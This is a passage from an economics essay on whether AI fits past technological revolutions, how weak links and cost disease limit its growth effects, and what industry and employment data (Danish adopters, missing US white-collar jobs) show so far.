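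A crash might also leave less behind than the canal and railway manias did. Data-centre buildings and power connections could last for decades, but AI chips become outdated within years.

Perez already counts two crashes in the computing surge, in 2000 and 2008, so an AI crash would be at least the third. If every crash that isn't followed by a broad boom just extends the turning point, no crash could count against her theory.

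The 1920s also fit Perez's account poorly. Factory productivity surged before the crash of 1929, during what she calls the installation of mass production. She could reply that electricity belonged to the previous revolution and was finishing its spread. Even so, productivity rose quickly across nearly all of manufacturing without a crash or new rules coming first, although the gains were shared very unequally.

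A crash in AI shares would only weakly support Perez's theory, since many booms end in crashes. If AI companies repaid their debts from sales to outside customers and investment levelled off without a crash, that would be evidence against AI fitting her pattern. A widely shared boom that followed without major reforms would be stronger evidence against it, because she claims that institutions have to change first. It would also be stronger evidence if reforms followed a crash but no broad boom came within, say, twenty years.

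General-purpose technology theory predicts that productivity gains will spread across industries, though it makes no prediction about crashes. If productivity growth speeds up in most industries, as it did in 13 of 14 industry groups in the 1920s, AI will have passed the same test as electricity. If the gains are still confined to software and a few other industries after several decades, AI will have been an important technology, but with a narrower use than the three criteria for a general-purpose technology suggested.

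## Weak links: how AI in some sectors could change growth and the industry mix

If AI transforms only some industries, total growth depends on how much people still need the products of the others. AI can write software and draft contracts, but it can't rewire a house. Rewiring is a weak link, meaning a necessary task that is hard to improve and so limits total output. Economists who stress weak links expect growth to speed up only slowly, even if AI becomes extremely good at office work. The logic is sound, but the forecasts depend heavily on how easily people can replace one kind of work with another, and on how long some tasks remain beyond the abilities of AI and robots.

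### What unlimited output is worth

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's cost disease to AI. In their model, GDP combines many tasks, each done by either people or machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, s, is below one, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

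Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned this into a formula that uses income shares. Suppose machines can suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks used to earn a share a of all income. If the output of every other task stays the same, GDP is multiplied by

(1 − a)^(−s/(1 − s)).

At s = 0.5, this works like travel time. If the train ride takes up half of a journey, making the ride instant lets you make twice as many journeys in the same time. If the station lift takes up 2% of the journey, making the lift instant lets you make only about 2% more.

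| Share of income (a) | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | + 0.9% | + 2% | + 6% |
| 33% | + 19% | + 50% | × 3.4 |
| 50% | + 35% | × 2 | × 8 |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so even unlimited software would add very little. The 33% row is a rough guess for all cognitive work, assuming it earns half of all pay. If s were one or more, unlimited output of any single task would make GDP unlimited.

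The formula leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If programmers and accountants could do the remaining human jobs as well as the people already in them, the labour available for those jobs would double. With s = 0.3, GDP would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. So much of the gain from automating office work depends on displaced workers finding useful work elsewhere, which many in the past didn't.

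### Why the improved industries shrink

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automation affects the industry mix in two opposite ways. When machines take over more tasks, the automated share of the economy grows. But as machines become more plentiful, the goods they produce get cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Nearly all tasks end up automated, yet workers still receive about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them have become so expensive. Industries that automated early keep shrinking as a share of GDP.

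AI could do the same to office-based services. The industries most exposed to it, such as finance, software and professional services, make up about a quarter of the American economy. If AI halved their costs and s were 0.5, their share would fall to about 19%, even though they would produce more. If it cut their costs by 90%, their share would fall to under 10%. Rising incomes could offset some of this, since people tend to want more services as they get richer.

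Computer making has already gone through something similar. OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) report, in slides also titled *Miracle or Myth*, that TFP in American computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007. The industry's share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

The weak-link argument predicts a fall in the industry's share, but this one is surprisingly small. If the industry's relative price had fallen as much as its productivity rose, an s of 0.3 would have cut its share to about 0.5%. The actual fall fits an s of about 0.9. Exports and new uses for computers may have held the share up, and the elasticity between products may differ from the one between tasks. The value of s still matters a great deal, because at s = 0.9, unlimited cognitive work would multiply GDP by 38.

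Jones and Tonetti give two arguments for a low value of s. The first is that most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one, and in their model s can't be higher than that elasticity. The second is that the share of American business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. The second argument has the same weakness as the case of computer making. With s = 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks, even a tenfold fall in the price of computing would have cut the share to about 0.9%. They would explain the difference by saying that computers kept taking over new tasks. That may well be true, but then the falling share is good evidence only that s is below one, not that it is as low as 0.3.

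### What past automation suggests

To see how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (productivity growth of machines − productivity growth of people).

The productivity in brackets is for individual tasks. The baseline covers improvement in people's own work and everything else that raises TFP. TFP in American private business has grown by roughly −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or 1.2%, a year since 1950. Nearly all of that growth therefore came from machines improving faster than people.

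A firm gains almost nothing when it first switches a task from a worker to a machine, because it switches as soon as the machine costs no more than the worker. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving at the task and the worker would not have. For example, a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than one was in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti also calculated how much growth would have been lost if firms had never automated another task after the first year of the data, even though existing machines kept improving:

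| US industry | TFP growth, % a year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail, 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Publishing and software, 1987–2017 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% |

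The last two columns are minimum estimates. The loss for private business is larger partly because its automation stops in 1950, which leaves more time for the weak links to hold back growth.

These results depend on a shaky measure of automation. No official statistics record what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was in each decade. For private business, the estimates rise from about a third of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation happened half as fast, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines drove growth. The idea that growth comes from using improving machines for more and more tasks is convincing, but the 87% figure is uncertain.

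They then simulated the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private business sector, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and GDP per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and gets close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop working somewhere before then.

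If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. But in the slower version, whether machines can eventually do everything makes almost no difference for 75 years, so arguments about the last few human tasks are a poor guide to the next few decades.

The model's long-run growth rate is very sensitive. It equals

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ),

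where Φ measures how strongly ideas raise output and output in turn pays for more ideas. Population grows by 1% a year. The slower version has a Φ of 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year, though it takes centuries to get there. At 0.90, the figure would be 9%, and above 1, growth explodes. Nobody can measure Φ accurately enough to tell these futures apart.

### Forecasts by industry

The OECD economists start from individual tasks instead of past growth. They estimate an industry's gain over ten years as

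gain per task × share of tasks AI can help with × share of firms that adopt AI.

The calculation assumes that AI raises productivity by 30% on each task it helps with. In the most exposed services, AI with additional software can help with up to 80% of tasks, compared with about 30% in farming, mining and construction. With 40% adoption, productivity rises by 9.6% in those services and 3.6% in the other three industries. The overall estimate adds up the gains across industries and includes the savings that each industry passes on to its business customers.

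*Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), which covers 65 American industries, forecasts a gain of up to 0.9 points a year. That would be large, since TFP growth in US private businesses has averaged 1.2% a year since 1950.

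Such uneven gains could cause cost disease, but the drag stays small if people substitute easily between products, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries. Suppose two industries start out the same size, use only labour, and AI doubles productivity in one of them. Total output then rises by this much:

| Elasticity between the two products | Workers can move | Workers can't move |
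|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 8% |

With an elasticity of 0.1, people want the two products in almost fixed proportions. If nobody can change industry, people have little use for most of the extra output, as in the earlier example of a government that forbids workers to leave the goods sector. In the *Supplemental Appendix* to the 2026 paper, Filippucci, Gal and Schief prove the general result that keeping workers in the fast-improving industry makes the drag worse.

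The real economy is somewhere between the last two columns. Workers do move, but mostly when they are young, so a decade of AI progress could cause more drag than a model with free movement predicts.

Productivity gains from AI differ across the G7 countries because of their industry mix and how quickly firms adopt AI. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) forecast that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the UK, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The five most exposed industries make up 23% to 25% of the economy in the United States and the UK, and around 15% in Italy, Japan and Germany. Forecast adoption by 2034 ranges from 30% to about 60% in the United States, Canada, the UK and Germany, and from 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.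 Germany therefore has fast adoption but a smaller share of the industries that gain most.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is much more pessimistic. *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) reports his estimate as 0.07 points a year, or 0.7% over ten years. He and the OECD economists agree fairly closely on the gain per task, so they must disagree about how much work AI will change. If the gain per task is 30%, Acemoglu's total implies that AI improves only 2% to 3% of the economy's work. The OECD's 2024 forecast implies roughly 8% to 20%, if we ignore the links between industries.

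In Kuusi's own model of Finland, AI adds 0.14 percentage points a year to growth if adoption is similar to what Acemoglu assumes, and 0.44 points if it is wider. The first figure is double Acemoglu's, partly because cheaper inputs help other industries and because firms invest more in response. In the model, AI eases cost disease by raising productivity in services where it had been growing slowly. If AI also shifts one percentage point of income from labour to computing, annual growth rises from 1.8% to 3.1%. There is little evidence of such a shift so far, and computers' share of income has fallen in the United States.

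By late 2026, the more pessimistic forecasts look too low, mainly because their inputs are old. The OECD's ratings of which tasks AI can help with are based on language models from 2023, and the seven experiments behind the 30% gain used AI from 2020 to 2023. Some of those experiments also reported time saved, which understates the gain in output because someone who finishes in 40% less time can do 67% more work. After correcting for this, Filippucci and colleagues get an average gain of 57%, or 41% without programming. The low-adoption scenario in their slides has 23% of American firms using AI after ten years, but 18% already did in late 2025. Many of those firms use it for only a few tasks, though, so the share of firms using AI overstates how much work has changed.

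### Scenarios to 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) look at a shorter period and a much wider range of outcomes in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They estimate that people used AI for about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, then assume three paths to 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
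|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | + 1.6% | + 8.3% | + 32.4% |
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
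| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | + 0.4% | − 0.3% | − 11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | + 1.1% | + 5.9% | + 33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

These scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for them. Charles Jones co-wrote this paper and both weak-link papers. The model still treats tasks as complements, with s at 0.5. The extreme scenario's fast growth comes from the assumption that AI spreads through nearly half of cognitive work in under four years. So weak links don't rule out rapid growth if AI improves enough of the economy at once.

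In the extreme scenario, total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI. The labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31%, and other workers together gain almost as much as cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' loss, but that is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

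The results for workers depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. If adding capital is harder than the paper assumes, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2% below the no-AI path instead of 9.7% above it. The second is how quickly wages adjust. If wages are fully flexible, cognitive workers' pay drops by 42% and their unemployment stays at 2.6%. If wages adjust very slowly, their pay rises slightly but 24% of them are out of work.

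Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. When they ran people's answers through the model, the median result was an 8.6% rise in GDP, close to the substantial scenario. This result reflects public expectations and isn't independent evidence that the scenario is likely, because most people have no special knowledge of AI.

The paper follows occupations, not industries, so it can't show how the industry mix would change. Its "cognitive" group covers 62% of workers and includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants as well as programmers. Its other group includes care assistants, cooks, drivers and builders. Hospitals employ many people from both groups, so we can't use the model to predict whether hospitals as a whole would grow or shrink. In the model, everyone in a group also earns the same wage, although AI will probably affect nurses and programmers very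 differently.

It also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. Builders and cooks do so well in the extreme scenario because AI makes the economy richer and robots don't compete with them.

### Which tasks stay hard

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people will probably keep doing for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal, and playing professional sports. These tasks are hard to automate for different reasons.

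Rewiring is hard to automate mainly because it requires seeing, moving and handling things, which people do naturally but which have been among the hardest abilities to build into machines. A good enough robot would remove this weak link. The business deal seems the least likely to remain a weak link, since it consists mostly of talk and judgement. Sport is the most likely to remain one because people pay to watch other people, and faster machines haven't put runners out of work. Some of the work in care and teaching is physical, and some may matter to people only if a human does it.

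Research could be an even more important weak link, since it determines how fast everything else improves. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still needs physical work such as experiments. They call this a likely lower bound, as their model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. The estimate looks particularly low for mathematics and software, which need few experiments. Drug development will probably speed up less, because trials in patients take years however quickly AI finds a molecule.

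In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real firms would aim their research at the weak links, where improvements are worth the most. AI could also make people more productive at these tasks by working alongside them, whereas in the model either a person or a machine does each task. If AI systems act as digital workers, their number could grow much faster than the human workforce.

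The point about directing research is the strongest of these, because weak links take up a growing share of spending and innovation tends to follow demand, as in the model of Comin and colleagues. Hospitals show that success isn't guaranteed, though. Digital workers help less than one might think, because even a large number of them can't do physical work such as rewiring a house.

Substitution may also get easier over time, because the elasticity s describes the choices people have now and inventions can add new ones. Baumol's horn quintet still needs five players, but a recording lets millions of people hear them without a concert ticket. An AI tutor might do the same for some teaching, and better preventive advice could replace some hospital visits. Duernecker and colleagues found that fast-improving and slow-improving services are substitutes, even though goods and services as a whole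 are complements. This is a good reason not to treat an s of 0.3 or 0.5 as fixed. But some things, such as housing, food and physical care, have no digital substitute, so s could stay low for a large part of what people buy.

### When slow growth hides a large change

Even if weak links do slow growth to a crawl, the economy may have changed enormously by then. Suppose cognitive services are a third of the economy, their output grows by 50% a year, and everything else stays the same. With s = 0.5, it goes like this:

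| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of cognitive services, compared with the start | × 1.5 | × 58 |
| GDP, compared with the start | + 12.5% | + 49% |
| GDP growth during the year | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Cognitive services' share of GDP | 25% | 0.9% |

By the tenth year, software, legal advice and tutoring have become almost free in this economy, and industries that used to earn a third of all income earn less than 1%. The growth rate reflects almost none of this, so the economy seems to be stagnating.

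The low growth reflects a real limit on how much people benefit, because people with 58 times as much legal advice place little value on getting more. In this example, they are only 49% better off. Real GDP could still understate the gain if statisticians miss new products and better quality, or if people use AI at home for things they never used to pay for.

### Once robots do physical work

Capable robots would add more than AI did on its own, because every weak link that disappears makes the earlier improvements more valuable. Suppose cognitive work and physical work each earn a third of GDP, and the last third goes to existing capital. With the other tasks held fixed, the formula gives:

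| Work that machines can do without limit | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | + 19% | + 50% |
| Cognitive and physical work | + 60% | × 3 |

Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD find the same pattern on a smaller scale. In their 2024 scenarios, combining AI with robotics spreads the gains to manual industries and raises total growth, even when demand is inelastic and workers can't change industry.

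The last third wouldn't stay fixed for long either, because robots could build more machines, including more robots. Jones and Tonetti get explosive growth this way when machines can do every task. In practice, the next weak links would probably be things like land, energy, minerals and the time it takes to get permission to build. Mining and electricity could then take a larger share of GDP, while care and construction might lose the share they had gained when only office work was automated.

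Capable robots would leave workers with much less to gain from moving between industries. With AI but no capable robots, a displaced accountant can at least look for work in industries where labour has become scarce and wages are rising. If robots can do that work too, the remaining jobs are those where people specifically want a human, and nobody knows how many there will be.

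## Measured effects of AI on industries so far

AI has clearly changed what American companies invest in, but there is only weak evidence that it has changed which industries people work in. Companies that build AI have grown extremely fast, and their suppliers, such as makers of memory chips and gas turbines, can't keep up with demand. In the industries that use AI most, such as finance and professional services, hiring has slowed, but it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown AI caused.

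### Building AI and supplying it

In a review for the US Federal Reserve, Carollo and colleagues find that firms producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output. Gross output includes bought-in inputs such as rented computing power, so it overstates the value these firms add. They also count as software firms, so their growth changes the mix within software more than between sectors.

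Plans for new data centres came to over $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve paper, as reported by the Chinese financial news site JRJ. Not all will go ahead on time. Some gas turbines now take over five years to arrive instead of two, and some local governments have restricted projects because of their demand for power and water.

About half of the spending goes on imports, so part of the change in the industry mix is happening abroad. For example, two South Korean companies supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM memory chips (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*).

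Imports also explain why the boom has added so little to American output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which lead people to spend more, brings the total to 0.6%. The extra demand also raises interest rates, which holds back house building. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that lower housing investment is offsetting the upward pressure on rates for now.

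Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in construction tied to data centres is 319,000 above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 0.2% of American jobs, and some of these workers would probably have been building houses otherwise. The effect could grow, since Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) suggests that data centres could need investment equal to 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032.

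Suppliers' prices have changed more visibly than their employment. Memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards have become more expensive. Consumer prices for video, audio, photographic and computing equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for three years. Figures at current prices therefore exaggerate how much the supplying industries have grown.

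### Which industries use AI

About 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. By December 2026, Fortune was reporting a Census figure of a quarter of all firms, and over 60% of computing and publishing firms. Adoption is highest in the information sector and in professional and technical services.

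Other surveys find that 58% to 78% of firms use AI. The results depend on how the question is worded, which firms take part and how much weight large firms get. Over 40% of American workers use AI at work, but only about 10% use it every day. Firms mostly use it for a few functions, such as marketing, personnel and finance, and seldom for research and development.

This limited use is consistent with the small effect on productivity. Soto and colleagues treat information, finance, and professional and business services as highly exposed to AI. Labour productivity has grown faster in these industries than elsewhere, but the trends have been fairly steady. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly predates generative AI.

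*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that American executives report larger gains from AI than those measured. These gains come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting. If the executives are right, some industries that use AI could expand instead of shedding workers.

There is also no sign yet that AI has made these industries' products cheaper. Software prices have risen, perhaps partly because firms are charging for new AI features. The price mechanism is therefore unlikely to have moved many workers out of these industries so far, although firms can still cut staff and keep the savings from automation as profit.

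### Danish firms that adopted early

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from Denmark. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, combined an official survey of firms' technology use with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. They compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same narrowly defined industries that reported no AI use.

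Adopters were larger than non-adopters and employed more people in exposed occupations, so directly comparing staff numbers would have been misleading. The researchers instead projected each firm's employment from its 2021 and 2022 figures and measured how far actual employment departed from that projection. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' employment had fallen 6% below projection after two years and 11% below by late 2025.

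| Group at firms that adopted AI in 2023 | Employment compared with its earlier path |
|---|---|
| All adopters | 11% below |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff (or the equivalent) | about 15% below |
| Larger adopters | no clear change |
| Occupations highly exposed to AI | 25% below |
| Other occupations | 7% below |
| Workers with under two years at the firm | about 24% below |

The firms reduced hiring instead of laying people off, and young graduates were affected most. Wages didn't change. Larger adopters moved towards less exposed occupations but kept total employment on its earlier path. The smaller firms account for the whole gap, so the loss would be well under 11% if the average gave more weight to firms with more workers.

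A firm's employment can be 11% below its projected path and still be growing. If it grew by 10% a year in 2021–22 and by 6% a year for the next three years, it would end up about 10.5% below its path. The projections are also based on two years when firms were recovering from the pandemic. If future adopters hired unusually fast then, they would have fallen further below their paths even without AI. Adopters and non-adopters both followed their paths closely before 2023, but this is only weak evidence that the projections are reliable, because the researchers fitted the paths to those same years.

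Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may adopt AI and limit hiring as part of the same plan. But their comparison is better than most, because firms in the same industry face much the same interest rates and economic conditions. Monthly data also made the effect detectable. When the researchers used annual balance sheets instead, the margin of error ran from about −8% to +5%, which was too wide. That may be why some other studies, such as the European one by Aldasoro and colleagues, found no job losses.

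Employment also fell in Danish industries that are highly exposed to AI, but AI adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the link between exposure and falling employment. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they had adopted AI. AI could still have caused some of that decline. For example, a translation agency that never uses AI can lose customers to it, and this method would not count the lost jobs as an effect of adoption.

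AI has hardly affected total employment in Denmark. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, said this suggested that people who might have joined firms adopting AI had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). The effect could grow as more firms have time to adjust. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) puts it at 59% by September 2026.

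### Missing white-collar jobs in the United States

American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, and unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Analysts had expected 80,000 new jobs and 4.1% unemployment. The drop in payrolls is far too small to distinguish from zero in a monthly survey, and it can't show how AI is affecting particular industries.

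Layoff counts are also of limited use for measuring AI's effects. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1% of their workers every month, around 1.6 million people, so the cuts attributed to AI would be about 0.3% of the total. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it when it was a reason.

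Slower hiring matters more, but measuring it requires guessing how many people firms would otherwise have hired. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, whose founders include the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

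Earlier in 2026, Gad Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* estimated a gap twice as large, using information, finance, and professional and business services. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of trend. Levanon extended the trend from 2015 to 2019, a period of steady expansion, while the other trend includes the recession of 2008. Neither figure is a precise count of missing jobs, because a reasonable change in the starting year can change the estimate this much.

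The actual change in employment gives a better idea of the industry mix. In April 2023, about 32.6 million of the roughly 155 million payroll jobs in the United States were white-collar by the Burning Glass measure. On these numbers, the white-collar share has since fallen from about 21% to 20%, or nearly 0.3 percentage points a year, slightly slower than manufacturing's share fell between 1996 and 2006. If Burning Glass counts jobs by industry, as Levanon does, this is a noticeable change in the industry mix, though it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

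### Interest rates, overhiring, ageing and offshoring

The timing suggests AI didn't start the slowdown. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023, and white-collar employment fell after April 2023, when few firms were using generative AI. The Burning Glass researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

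Levanon gives three reasons to doubt that overhiring is the main explanation:

- The information sector accounts for less than a tenth of the missing jobs, so this isn't just a correction in technology companies. But all three sectors are about 8% short, and information's part of the gap is small mainly because the sector is small. Many technology firms, such as those that design computer systems for other companies, also belong to professional and business services.
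- The gap is still widening, whereas a temporary shock should fade. But the trend adds about 700,000 jobs every year, so the gap widens even if employment just stays flat.
- Output kept growing while employment stalled, which fits a rise in productivity. This is the strongest of the three, though it is hard to reconcile with the steady trends that Soto and colleagues found.

Recent job openings are also evidence against a permanent fall in demand for office workers. In October 2026, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). These two increases add up to more than the 214,000 rise for the whole economy, so combined openings in other industries must have fallen. But this is only one month of data, and the overall hiring rate didn't rise.

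Slow growth in the workforce could also explain some of the missing jobs, but not all of them. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that job creation and labour-force growth were both close to zero in 2025. When there are fewer new workers to hire, every industry tends to fall below its old trend. But the number of white-collar jobs fell while other jobs grew. If white-collar employment had kept its April 2023 share of all jobs, there would be about 1.5 million more of these jobs today.

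Ageing can still affect the industry mix by raising demand for health care. For example, the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that demand for radiologists has risen, partly because the population is getting older, even though hospitals can now choose from hundreds of approved AI imaging products. A growing health sector lowers the white-collar share even if AI has no effect on offices. Comparing white-collar industries with other industries outside health care would remove much of this problem.

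Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a bank moves its customer service to India, it employs fewer Americans and its measured productivity rises, much as if it had used AI. Offshoring should also increase imports of business services, which AI alone should not, so trade data could help separate the two. A firm might also do both, using AI to make work abroad easier to manage.

The best American evidence for an effect of AI comes from payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms, while employment of older workers in the same occupations kept growing. *AI Paradox* (Brault, Yang and Haghighi, 2026) summarizes this work and adds that the fall is concentrated where AI mainly automates tasks and is much smaller where it helps people do them. Higher interest rates,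 which can also make firms stop hiring beginners, don't obviously explain this difference.

### A different mix or different jobs

A fall in exposed jobs doesn't tell us whether the industry mix has changed. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 20 work in office industries such as finance and consulting. Across all industries, 30 people do work that AI can do, and AI eliminates four of those jobs. This could happen in three ways:

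| | Office industries' share of workers | Exposed jobs | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20% | 30 | 100 |
| Office industries lose four workers, who find other work elsewhere | 16% | 26 | 100 |
| Every industry replaces some exposed workers with other staff | 20% | 26 | 100 |
| Every industry cuts exposed jobs in proportion to its size | 20% | 26 | 96 |

Only the first case changes the industry mix, but a study of occupations would show the same loss of exposed jobs in all three. To tell them apart, we need figures for each occupation within each industry, like those Bárány and Siegel used for routine work, and figures for total employment.

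So far there are signs of change both within industries and between them. Large Danish adopters of AI changed which jobs they offered without cutting their total staff. In American industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. Some graduates are also moving into other industries. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) reports that those who studied subjects exposed to AI are ending up in shops and restaurants.

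Industry statistics can also mislead when AI replaces outside contractors. If a car maker stops paying a translation agency and its own staff use AI instead, employment shifts from services to manufacturing in the figures, even though the car maker hires nobody. Outsourcing a factory's cleaning has the opposite effect.

Data on output and prices would help show whether AI is the cause. If AI is making an industry more productive, its output should stay steady or grow while employment falls, and competition should eventually lower its prices. If the cause is weak demand or high interest rates, output should weaken too, and hiring should recover when conditions improve. The most informative test may come when interest rates fall. If banks and consultancies then grow without hiring young graduates again, high rates will no longer be a convincing explanation.
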